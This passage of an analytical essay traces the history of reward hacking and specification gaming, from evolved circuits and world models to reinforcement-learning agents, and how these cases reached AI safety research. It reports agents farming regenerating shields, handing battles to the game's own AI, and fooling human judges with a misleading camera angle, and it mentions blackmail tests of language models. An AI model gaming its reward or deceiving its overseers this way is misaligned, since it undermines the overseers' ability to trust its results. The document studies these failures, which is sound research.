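A simulator can also be a neural network, often called a world model, that has learned to predict what happens next. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one in 2018 for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded a player making random moves, trained the network to predict the consequences of each move, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible inside the network's predictions. The controller never played the real game during training.

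Some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the world model from shooting, but these didn't affect the monsters in the real game. When the world model's predictions had almost no randomness, the best controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the world model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 achieved by moving at random.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that a controller could not rely on any particular error. At the best setting, the controller survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the task. The training environment had become harder than the real one. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753. Jakobi had described the same trade-off, in which too little variation leaves errors open to exploitation and too much makes the task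 difficult to learn.

A world model is harder to repair than the simulators of Sims or Feldt, which had particular bugs that a programmer could find and correct. A learned model can be wrong wherever the recordings it learned from were sparse, and a controller that plays better than the recorded player will tend to reach those situations. Collecting new recordings from the improved controller can help, but the next controller may expose different errors.

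### Conditions that nobody varied

Each of these methods protects only against dependence on the conditions it varies. In a recent example, Menlo's developers found that robots failed because a message inside the robot arrived late, a program missed its deadline or small errors in a motion sensor accumulated, not because the simulated friction was 3% off. A simulator can randomise all of these, but only after somebody has realised that they matter. Jakobi had considered identifying such conditions the hardest part of the method, because many are accidental by-products of how the simulator was written.

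A complete list of conditions would not remove the difficulty, because conditions can interact. If each of the seven items in Thompson's envelope had only two extremes, there would be 128 combinations. At five seconds each, testing one candidate under all of them would take almost 11 minutes, and a run as long as the original would take about five years on a single set of equipment. Researchers therefore have to sample the combinations, and a circuit that fails only when high temperature and low voltage occur together may never be tested under that combination during evolution.

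For some purposes, it may be better to adapt a circuit when conditions change than to prepare it for every condition in advance. The scheme described by NASA would have evolved a new circuit whenever the temperature went outside the old one's range. In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays* (2000), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues compared the two strategies for handling component faults. In one, they introduced known faults during evolution and scored each circuit by its average performance. In the other, they evolved circuits without faults, and when a fault occurred, they searched the population for a circuit that still worked and let it evolve further.

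They tried both strategies on a simple logic gate, evolved on real chips, and on an analogue multiplier, evolved in SPICE. For the same degree of fault tolerance, evolving without faults gave better performance and took less computing time. The result resembles Thompson's experience in the new region of the chip, where another member of the population was already almost perfect. But a spacecraft that used this strategy would have to detect the fault, carry a population of spare circuits and test them safely. It would also have to survive without the failed circuit until the search found a replacement.

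## Repairs to the fitness function

Varying the chip, the temperature or the simulator only helps with conditions that someone has already thought of. Experimenters often discover a flaw when a candidate scores well for the wrong reason, and then repair the fitness function by changing the score or the test behind it. Thompson's tone discriminator is a well-documented example. The 1997 paper gives the formula, its constants and the reason for them, and mentions an earlier score that failed.

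### The wire that scored above zero

During each of a candidate's ten test tones, an integrator added up the output voltage, so its final reading reflected the average. Thompson combined the ten readings like this:

```
fitness = c × | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

k1 = 1 / 30,730.746
k2 = 1 / 30,527.973
```

The factor *c* only sets the scale, which didn't affect the search because the algorithm selected parents by rank. Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the difference, so either tone could produce the higher voltage. Thompson recommends this kind of tolerance in general because a problem with more acceptable solutions is easier to solve.

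The constants *k1* and *k2* are meant to give a score of zero to a useless circuit, a plain wire from input to output. A square wave is high half the time at any frequency, so the wire's output averages about 2.5 volts for both tones, and equal constants should have worked. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so Thompson chose the constants by experiment. Their ratio implies that the wire's reading was 0.66% higher for the 1 kHz tone.

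If both constants had been 1, a wire would have earned roughly 0.3% of a perfect score. That would be enough to rank first at the start of a run, when no candidate can do the task and nearly all of them score about zero. The wire would then pass unchanged into the next generation and have the most offspring. Mutations that broke the wire would lower the score, and to raise it, a single mutation would have to produce a circuit that separated the tones by more than the measuring error did. Thompson found that wires were an inescapable local optimum, meaning that they outscored every other candidate within a few mutations of them.

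The calibration slightly rewarded circuits that put out a constant 5 volts. Such a circuit gives the same reading for both tones, but the calibration's unequal constants turn those equal readings into a score slightly above zero. The best circuit in the first generation behaved this way. Thompson attributes its score to noise, but the unequal constants probably contributed. The search did not get stuck there, and by generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input. A perfect copy would have scored zero, so this circuit's score must have come from some imperfection in the copy, perhaps the fast ripple on the high half of each wave.

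The ripple also helps explain why the earlier score failed. That score measured only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. The ripple lowered the output slightly, but it still counted as a 1, so a threshold score would have treated the circuit as a plain copy. A circuit that puts out 4.8 volts for one tone and 4.6 for the other has made a little progress, which the averaged score rewards, but the threshold score records a 1 both times. Until a mutation moves the output across the threshold, all such candidates tie and selection between them is random.

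Rewarding small improvements requires an instrument precise enough to detect them. Thompson's instrument summed 256 short readings per tone to get 16-bit accuracy from an 8-bit converter. That precision also picked up the wire's false advantage, which was less than one step of a single 8-bit reading.

The threshold score was arguably more faithful to the task, which called for a clean high or low output. The averaged score measured this less directly and was easier to exploit, but it let the search progress through small improvements. Layzell's reward for amplitude involved the same compromise, since it helped oscillators start but also favoured radios. Making a score stricter can therefore prevent the search from finding anything.

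### Changing the measure or the test

Thompson could measure the fault and cancel it, but researchers find other faults one at a time. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the score. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this. The next results also had very low energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They had presumably tested their model on arrangements that a physicist would consider, but the search could try others. Similarly, Krcah's second score for jumping excluded motionless towers but rewarded creatures that toppled head first.

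In other experiments the measure is sound, but a flaw in the test lets solutions score well without the intended ability. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects at random in every generation so that no network could inherit knowledge of which ones to eat, but they always presented food and poison alternately. The best networks had almost no connections, ignored most of what they sensed, and alternated between eating and not eating.

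Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, because a network that alternates its answers is then right only about half of the time. But such a repair lets luck affect the score. Over ten objects, a network that guesses will get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so each network needs a longer test.

Repairing a test can also make new strategies possible. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. In early versions the playing area had no edge, and the hiders always won by picking up a wall and backing away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for going outside it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the agents then developed as many as six strategies in turn. After about 25 million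 games, the hiders were using objects to shut the seekers out. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in.

Two later tricks relied on faults in the simulated physics. Seekers got on top of a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner of the playing area, which existed only because of the earlier repair, at an angle that sent them through the outer wall. Finding an exploit that takes more than 100 million games to appear requires a lot of computation, and so does checking that a repair has removed it.

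The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, introduced by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues in 2019, had flaws in both its scoring and its software. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle from the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shield so that they could start learning before they had won a whole battle. But one type of enemy has shields that regenerate. If such an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it at once earns 150 points, while letting the shield recover ten times first earns 650. The agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then attack them again.

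In another experiment, the agents got no reward for intermediate steps. They learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's own, fairly competent program then took over and fought for them. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues place this after the shield problem was fixed, but Jakob Foerster, who told them the story, places it in the first experiments without intermediate rewards, so the order is uncertain. In either order, removing the reward for damage would stop agents from farming shields but would not stop them from letting the game's program win their battles.

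### Ruling designs out

If one component or type of behaviour causes the problem, the experimenter can forbid it. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. But it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller worked without them.

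The ban did little harm because another solution existed. It also depended on physicists who understood the machine well enough to recognise the danger. A score that included mechanical strain would have been more general, but somebody would have had to measure the strain and decide how much of it to accept for a given gain in stability.

A ban can also exclude something useful without anyone noticing. When researchers train a simulated humanoid robot to walk, they commonly end the trial once its torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule because they wanted to find as many gaits as possible. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide by moving its hips, with its feet off the ground almost all of the time. Few people would want a robot to move like that, but the usual rule prevents researchers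 from seeing the gait and judging it for themselves.

### Asking a person

Another option is interactive evolution, in which people choose which candidates will breed, so nobody has to write a fitness function. Lehman thinks that some form of it could help with nearly every safety problem in evolutionary computation, but warns that the work is monotonous and exhausting. Thompson's run needed about 250,000 evaluations, which would take a human judge almost 350 hours at five seconds each.

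Researchers therefore often train a model to predict what the person would say. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which came closer to the goal. Their system learned a reward function from the answers and trained the agent on it. In one task, a simulated gripper had to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the agent learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The agent could learn this without any notion of a judge, because the judges chose clips that looked like grasping whether or not the gripper touched anything.

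The researchers repaired the test again, this time by adding visual cues that helped the human scorer judge depth. This solved that particular problem, but a scorer can make other mistakes, and training will favour any behaviour that benefits from them.

Human judgement can also correct a formula instead of replacing it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a reward function that a person has written. They then collect comparisons between this agent's behaviour and that of a trusted, though not necessarily good, reference agent. Their method uses the comparisons to learn a correction, which is added to the original reward, and the cycle repeats. When the original reward ranks two behaviours wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward for the worse one, because most known exploits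 involve rewards that are too high.

On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a statistical model supplied the preferences in these experiments, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a judge who sees the scene from a misleading angle, as the gripper's judge did.

Judging only the final result takes much less work. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The best solutions scored very well on a standard measure in geology. But the layers they proposed were chaotic piles of angular rocks, and an expert who looked at them said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. A single inspection was enough to reject the result, but the researchers would still have had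 to turn the expert's objection into something the search could use.

### Dropping the fixed objective

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, replaces the target with a score for how much a candidate's behaviour differs from anything the search has produced before. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze in which a long dead end passes close to the exit. A score based on distance from the exit will draw the robot into the dead end and keep it there, since leaving it initially means moving further from the exit. Under novelty search, going into the dead end soon stops being new, and the search moves on to other corridors.

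A search without a target still has a score, and an agent can exploit it. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had already seen. It left the first room quickly, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and walking people kept changing the picture and earning it rewards. Whidden then required screens to differ more before they earned a reward, and the agent explored the rest of the map. He was using reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus rather than novelty search, but both require someone to decide which differences count.

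Novelty search also does not favour useful behaviours over useless ones. Quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites, which produced the robot that walked on its elbows, restore the objective in a weaker form by keeping the best candidate in each of many categories. The score can still be wrong, but a candidate that exploits it can displace only others in its own category. If Krcah had sorted his creatures by height, the towers would have replaced only other tall creatures. However, much of the search effort goes into categories nobody needs.

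### When a score can mislead

Repairs so often lead to new exploits that it is natural to ask whether a safe score is possible at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who mention Layzell's radio in their opening paragraph, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the designer actually uses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that:

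```
true value of π < true value of π′     and     proxy value of π > proxy value of π′
```

In other words, moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A tie does not count. Here is an example with three policies and two proxies:

| Policy | True value | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Proxy 1 is unhackable. It scores B and C equally, but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Proxy 2 is hackable because it ranks C above B, even though C is worse. If the designer makes C unavailable, Proxy 2 also becomes unhackable, without any change to the proxy itself. The tokamak team did this by taking away the coils.

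Adding policies can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent may also choose at random at the start, following A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise. The true value of this mixture is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and its value under Proxy 1 is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5. Proxy 1 was safe for the original three policies, but it is now hackable because it gives the mixture a higher score than B, which scores only 3 although its true value is 6.

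Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The result still holds when considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains some policy along with every slight variation on it.

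For a finite set of policies, by contrast, the original theorem guarantees an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the theorem left out. Suppose that B takes each action in each situation exactly as often, on average, as an even mixture of A and C. Every possible reward then gives B a value halfway between those of A and C. The true values in the table fit this pattern, but a proxy that gave B and C equal values would have to give A the same value, so Proxy 1 could not exist. The guarantee therefore requires that the policies' average action frequencies do not all lie on one line.

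The proof for the finite case obtains the safe proxy by adjusting the true reward, but a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy. A proxy can also look like a sensible simplification and still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic alone higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

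The definition is also very strict, because it counts any reversed pair, however unlikely a search is to encounter it. Proxy 2 ranks the best policy, A, first, so a search that reached A would end well despite the flaw. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. They cite an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

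*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to faulty simulators, where one policy looks better than another but is worse in reality. Whenever a simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward in the real environment would reverse it too. This supports the earlier observation that one can often blame the same failure on either the score or the test. The converse does not hold, and even for a finite set of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee a safe simulator.

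Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the optimisation itself. One method is to penalise an agent for departing from trusted behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists this as one of the main current approaches, along with correcting the reward and involving people. Designers don't have to predict the exploits to use such a penalty, but they do need a trusted behaviour to start from, which Thompson did not have. The penalty also discourages the unfamiliar designs that the Sussex researchers were looking for.

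### Whether patching is enough

For decades, experimenters repaired their fitness functions without any of this theory. Lehman wrote in 2019 that reward hacking in evolutionary computation is "often solved through iteration". The experimenter sees an undesirable result, changes the score, and may then have to deal with a different exploit. Lehman also noted that these failures usually happen before the final version of an experiment and are never published. The published record therefore cannot show how many repairs a typical experiment needs, or how often experimenters give up, as the physicists did.

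Dharna and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that retraining a system after each newly discovered exploit "cannot reliably prevent" it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses, and that researchers should remain suspicious of a new objective even after extensive testing. Their cases show that a patched system can fail again, but not how often this happens.

Stanley and Lehman's objection, in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, goes further. As Dharna and colleagues summarise it, a sufficiently ambitious objective is bound to mislead a search, because the steps that lead to it rarely look like progress. On this view, even a score that described the goal perfectly would fail, so patching the score would not solve the problem. Thompson's threshold score is a small example, since it measured the goal faithfully but evolution made no progress with it. Yet Thompson then found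 a different fixed score that worked, and organisms in Avida evolved a difficult operation when simpler ones were also rewarded. Both results suggest that a designer can sometimes mark out the intermediate steps. Stanley and Lehman's argument is strongest for goals so remote that nobody knows the steps, but it is hard to tell in advance which goals those will be.

Joel Lehman is an author of all three works, which suggests that the positions are more compatible than they look. In his 2019 chapter, Lehman says that reward hacking in simulation may waste little more than the experimenter's time, but that the need for trial and error is a serious obstacle once evolution takes place in the real world. A defender of patching can accept this and still argue that patching is enough where failures do little harm and are visible and repeatable.

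Most of the simulated cases meet these conditions. A creature that falls over instead of walking wastes some computing time, a video shows what went wrong, and the experimenter can change the score and run the same test again. The experimenter needs only a working result and doesn't have to prove that the new score is unhackable. Even so, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and editing the reward by hand is slow and requires expertise that many people who need such systems lack.

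The conditions that a mistake be visible and do little harm can fail separately. The physicists could see the tokamak controller's mistake, but it strained a real machine that further use might have broken. The gripper's mistake did little harm, but the people whose judgement supplied the score could not see it. The StarCraft agents' rewards rose just as they would have if the agents had been learning to fight, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they watched the battles.

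A failure needs to be repeatable so that researchers can test the repair. Ofria could run Avida again after changing the test environment, and found that some organisms were still getting past the test. Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron, which was easy to repeat once researchers had noticed the link. If a failure depends on a rare combination of conditions that nobody recorded, the experimenter can change the fitness function but can't check whether the change worked.

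## Collected accounts and their route into AI safety

Researchers who fixed a fitness function rarely published the failure that prompted the fix. A paper on evolved walking, for example, might describe the set-up that worked but omit the weeks of failed runs in which the creatures fell over. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers treated exploits as a distraction because an exploit usually meant that the search had found a bug, optimised something uninteresting or failed to answer the research question. Surprise is also subjective, so it fits poorly into the impersonal style of a scientific paper. Researchers instead told these stories within their own groups and as comic relief in talks, where details changed or disappeared.

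Lehman adds that experimenters have a reason to fix a faulty score quietly, because it can look like their own failure. If a robot damages itself while learning, researchers likewise build a guard rail and carry on, and few would consider the damage worth a paper. When no easily computed score works for a task, they are likely to drop the task without publishing anything.

### Three collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper, which came out as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The accounts fall into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Many of them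 describe successes rather than failures.

Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, and its main safeguard is that the accounts are first-hand. Someone who ran an experiment can correct errors that an outsider would repeat, but may also misremember it. Sims's creatures were about 25 years old by the time of the collection. Ofria contributed to two published accounts of the Avida organisms, and the accounts differ on what the organisms did in the test.

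Everyone who wrote a chosen submission became a co-author. Thompson, Layzell and Bird are not among the co-authors, so none of the 32 accounts came from them, and the best-known hardware cases had to reach AI safety by another route.

The second collection is a public list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged examples from several lists and thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Joel Lehman and Alex Irpan, among others, for collecting them. Anyone can submit an example through a form. Krakovna checks whether it is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution, and sometimes shortens the description. The entries cite their original sources, which vary in quality. The entry on Eurisko, a program that gained points by falsely inserting its own name as the author of valuable items, cites a 1984 article.

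In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the title phrase to mean essentially what others call reward hacking. According to DeepMind, the list had around 60 examples by then.

Dharna and colleagues published the third collection, *AI Finds A Way*, in August 2026 as a sequel to the first. It has 26 accounts from across machine learning, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the scientists. The other ten come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes asked the researchers for clarification or new details. They separate the researchers' words from their own summaries, list the source of every account, and invite further submissions. They also retell the story of Layzell's radio, which Bird and Layzell published in 2002.

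Dharna and colleagues mostly excluded staged tests, such as putting a language model in a fictional company to see whether it will blackmail someone. They wanted behaviour that surprised people who were working on something else. This avoids the objection that the experimenters arranged the result, but it also leaves out studies in which researchers run the same test many times and count the outcomes.

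### What a collection can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, such as an evolved circuit acting as a radio and picking up a signal its designer never meant to supply. A collection adds variety by showing faults in scores, simulators, test files and human judges, which suggests that no single precaution would prevent them all.

Collections can also show that similar failures occur under different methods. Sims's evolved creatures exploited errors in simulated physics, and so did the hide-and-seek agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning. Evolution and reinforcement learning alter their candidates in very different ways, but both favour whatever scores well, so selection by score is a plausible common cause. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other respects and the collectors were looking for such similarities.

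The 90 submissions cannot show how often experiments produce surprises, because the call for submissions did not ask about runs in which nothing odd happened. If the contributors had run 1,000 experiments in total, about 9% would have produced a surprise that they reported. If they had run 100,000, the figure would be 0.09%. Either figure could be far below the true rate, because a researcher with ten good stories may have sent only one. Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes highlights how common such results are, but rare events can also take many forms.

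The growth of a list is also a poor measure of how common these failures are. A follow-up to *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions, which would have happened even if the failures had not become more frequent. The three collections are also not independent, so an example that appears in all three should be counted only once. Krakovna's list draws on the one by Lehman and colleagues, and Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune all co-wrote the 2026 paper.

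The accounts are also weak evidence about causes, since most contain the researcher's explanation but no experiment that tests it. An explanation can make a failure look easier to avoid than it was. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, because a reader who already knows that a tall creature can score well by toppling over will find it hard to believe that a competent experimenter missed this.

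### Retellings of the tone discriminator

Thompson's circuit became famous mainly through journalism. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997) described it in *New Scientist*, and *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) retold the story on Damn Interesting, a website of curious facts. Several details differ from Thompson's own paper.

| Detail | Davidson, 1997 | Damn Interesting, 2007 | Thompson's paper |
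|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that mattered | 32, plus five with no path to the output | 37 | 32 in all, including those with no path to the output |
| Effect of disabling the cells with no path | The circuit stopped working | Disabling any one of them destroyed the ability to tell the tones apart | Severe for one cell, small for one in the top-left corner |
| Test in a new place | Another region of the same chip: unreliable | Other chips of the same type: unreliable | Another region of the same chip: about 7% worse |
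| Size compared with a human design | Under a tenth of the components | A fraction of the resources | Significantly less silicon, with no figure |
| How the cells with no path acted | Possibly capacitance or induction | Most likely magnetic fields | Possibly the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling |

The number 37 looks like the sum of Davidson's 32 and five, which counts the puzzling cells twice. The 2007 article's claim about other chips is roughly right, although the original experiment had not shown it. In the 1997 paper, Thompson raised the possibility that the circuit would fail on another chip but tested it only on a different region of the same one. Later work found that it performed worse elsewhere.

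Davidson also reports a demonstration that the paper does not mention, in which Thompson said "go" and "stop" into a microphone and another evolved circuit told the words apart. Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works", which was a fair summary in 1997. Thompson and Layzell explained most of the process in 1999, but Damn Interesting was still telling readers in 2007 that nobody knew how it worked.

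The 2007 article itself became a reference. The further-reading list in *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, includes it but not Thompson's paper.

Davidson's article included a discussion of safety that later retellings mostly dropped. Inman Harvey of the Sussex group asked how acceptable an evolved part would be in a safety-critical system if nobody knew how it worked, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher, was less worried. Marchal said that engineers never test every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and that if a problem appeared, they could add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better circuit. Both thought the answer was to test exhaustively under all the likely conditions. The article appeared nearly 20 years before AI safety researchers began to cite the Sussex circuits.

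### Retellings of the radio

Accounts of Layzell's radio experiment have changed in similar ways. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes only one circuit doing this and calls it cheating, whereas Bird and Layzell wrote of "some" circuits. Salon quotes Layzell as reacting with "a mixture of respect and humor". Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the experiment to a team from Duke University, but Bird and Layzell gave their affiliations as the University of Sussex and Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. The error probably comes from a copy of their paper on a Duke website.

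How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* makes a more consequential change. It reports that the experiment settled on a reliable wave, almost indistinguishable from a human-designed oscillator's, although the real signals were weak and unsteady. It then describes the search as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation", but there was no simulation, since the circuits had been on a physical board in a room full of computers from the start.

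The difference affects what researchers can learn from the story about containing an AI system. The radio is good evidence that a designer's list of a system's inputs can be incomplete, but not that a search can get past a barrier, because nobody had put up a barrier against radio waves.

### The first citations in AI safety

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, introduced the circuits to many readers who had never heard of evolvable hardware. Bostrom uses them to illustrate how a search can satisfy a formal criterion in a way its user neither expected nor intended. How We Get To Next calls the mention of the radio a passing reference. *Surprising examples of non human optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with describing the radio and the tone discriminator. It links to Bird and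 Layzell's paper for the radio and to the Damn Interesting article for the tone discriminator. It says the radio experiment was meant to produce an oscilloscope, but the intended product was an oscillator.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out a research programme for preventing accidents in machine learning. Its section on reward hacking says that genetic algorithms often find unexpected but formally correct solutions, such as a circuit meant to keep time that instead became a radio receiving the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The paper cites Bird and Layzell's paper and Thompson's *Artificial evolution in the physical world* (1997) for this, but does not describe the tone discriminator.

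The radio takes up one clause, but the argument around it bears directly on why the record was so thin. Amodei and colleagues consider the view that each faulty objective is merely a failure of competence by the person who wrote it. If so, the cases have little in common and the remedy is to choose better objectives. They answer that many of the failures have general causes, which researchers can study. For example:

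- The designer can observe the goal only partly. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- A measure can track success under ordinary conditions and stop doing so under strong optimisation. A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain.
- Some part of the environment has to compute the reward, so a system with enough freedom to act can tamper with it.

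These causes fit earlier cases that the paper does not mention. Layzell's equipment sampled each circuit too briefly to tell a radio from an oscillator, and GenProg's programs could delete the file that held the correct answers. An experimenter in the 1990s might have recorded each as a separate mistake. Amodei and colleagues gave researchers a reason to report such mistakes, because if the mistakes share a cause, each new case is evidence about it.

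The citation shows that the authors knew about the radio and found it a useful example, but not that AI safety got the idea of reward hacking from evolvable hardware. Their argument would have stood without the radio. The same section also draws on Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. It cites theoretical work on "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and studies of feedback loops in advertising systems.

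Later writers often begin the history with this paper. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies theories from criminology to reward hacking, says researchers have recognised it as a practical safety problem for a decade, and cites Amodei and colleagues. That is a reasonable date for AI safety, but the phenomenon itself is older, since the 2016 paper cites a circuit from 2002.

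### The boat that did not finish the race

Later in 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the score came from hitting targets along the route. According to EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking*, the boat drove in circles hitting targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20% higher than human players.

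Amodei had cited the radio only months earlier, so he already knew of the problem from the older work. But the boat's behaviour arose independently, in a different kind of system trained by a different method, because the score was faulty. A video of the boat shows the problem immediately, whereas the radio requires some explanation of amplifiers and aerials. The boat also came from reinforcement learning, which many safety researchers were working on, so nobody had to argue that a lesson from evolution applied.

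The EA Crux Project page lists the boat beside evolved creatures that grew tall and fell over, and dates the creatures to 2018. Sims had evolved such creatures in the early 1990s, and 2018 appears to be the date of the collection that made them more widely known. Scholarly work also sometimes cites a collection in place of the original experiments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, among other sources, to support its statement that many agents exploit errors in their rewards. A collection is a convenient reference for a general claim, but readers have to search it to learn what any particular experiment did.

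### A chapter and the people in both fields

Lehman's 2019 chapter carried ideas in the opposite direction, from AI safety to evolutionary computation. Lehman takes the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and examines how each arises when evolution is the training method. The four problems other than reward hacking had received less attention, which Lehman attributes to researchers usually designing their experiments to avoid them.

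Negative side effects are the clearest example. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room has reached its goal but done damage that the score did not measure. In a typical evolutionary robotics experiment, the simulated room contains only walls and objects needed for the task, so there is nothing to break. Safe exploration, which means learning without catastrophic mistakes, matters little when a crash wastes only computing time. Scalable oversight concerns how to combine a score that is easy to compute but unreliable with occasional checks that take more effort, and experimenters tended to choose tasks for which an easily computed score was good enough. The fifth problem is robustness to situations that did not occur in training. Lehman notes that some experiments tested the result only under the training conditions, so nobody learned how it would behave under others.

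Lehman also looks for methods that the two fields could exchange. Evolutionary researchers already used fast learned models in place of slow fitness tests, much as safety researchers train a model to predict human judgements. They also had methods for estimating which simulated robots would work in reality. Lehman compares the gap between a simulator and the world with the gap between an easily measured score and the true goal. Quality-diversity algorithms could also search for varied situations in which a trained system fails. Lehman cites a study that used novelty search to probe the hidden behaviour of a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks.

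A version of that last idea had already reached AI safety. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images that looked like nothing in particular to a person but that a neural network classified with great confidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites their paper, and all three later helped write the 2018 collection. Safety researchers had thus noted evolution as a way to find faults in other systems, as well as for the faults in its own results.

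Shared authors are better evidence than similar ideas that one field drew on another. Lehman worked on novelty search before writing the 2019 chapter, and has co-written two of the three collections. Clune came from evolutionary robotics and artificial life, and helped lead the first and third collections. Krakovna came from AI safety, used examples from the first collection in her list, and then worked on the third. The three connect AI safety mainly with evolution in simulation and robotics, and none of them took part in the Sussex or Jet Propulsion Laboratory experiments on chips.

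### What travelled

It seems that the striking hardware cases reached AI safety, while the papers on how the circuits worked and how to make them robust did not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists 170 references, two of which concern evolved hardware: the radio paper and Thompson's *Artificial evolution in the physical world*. It does not cite Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the tone discriminator, Thompson's papers on robust circuits, Jakobi's on unreliable simulators, or those of Stoica and colleagues on mixtrinsic evolution.

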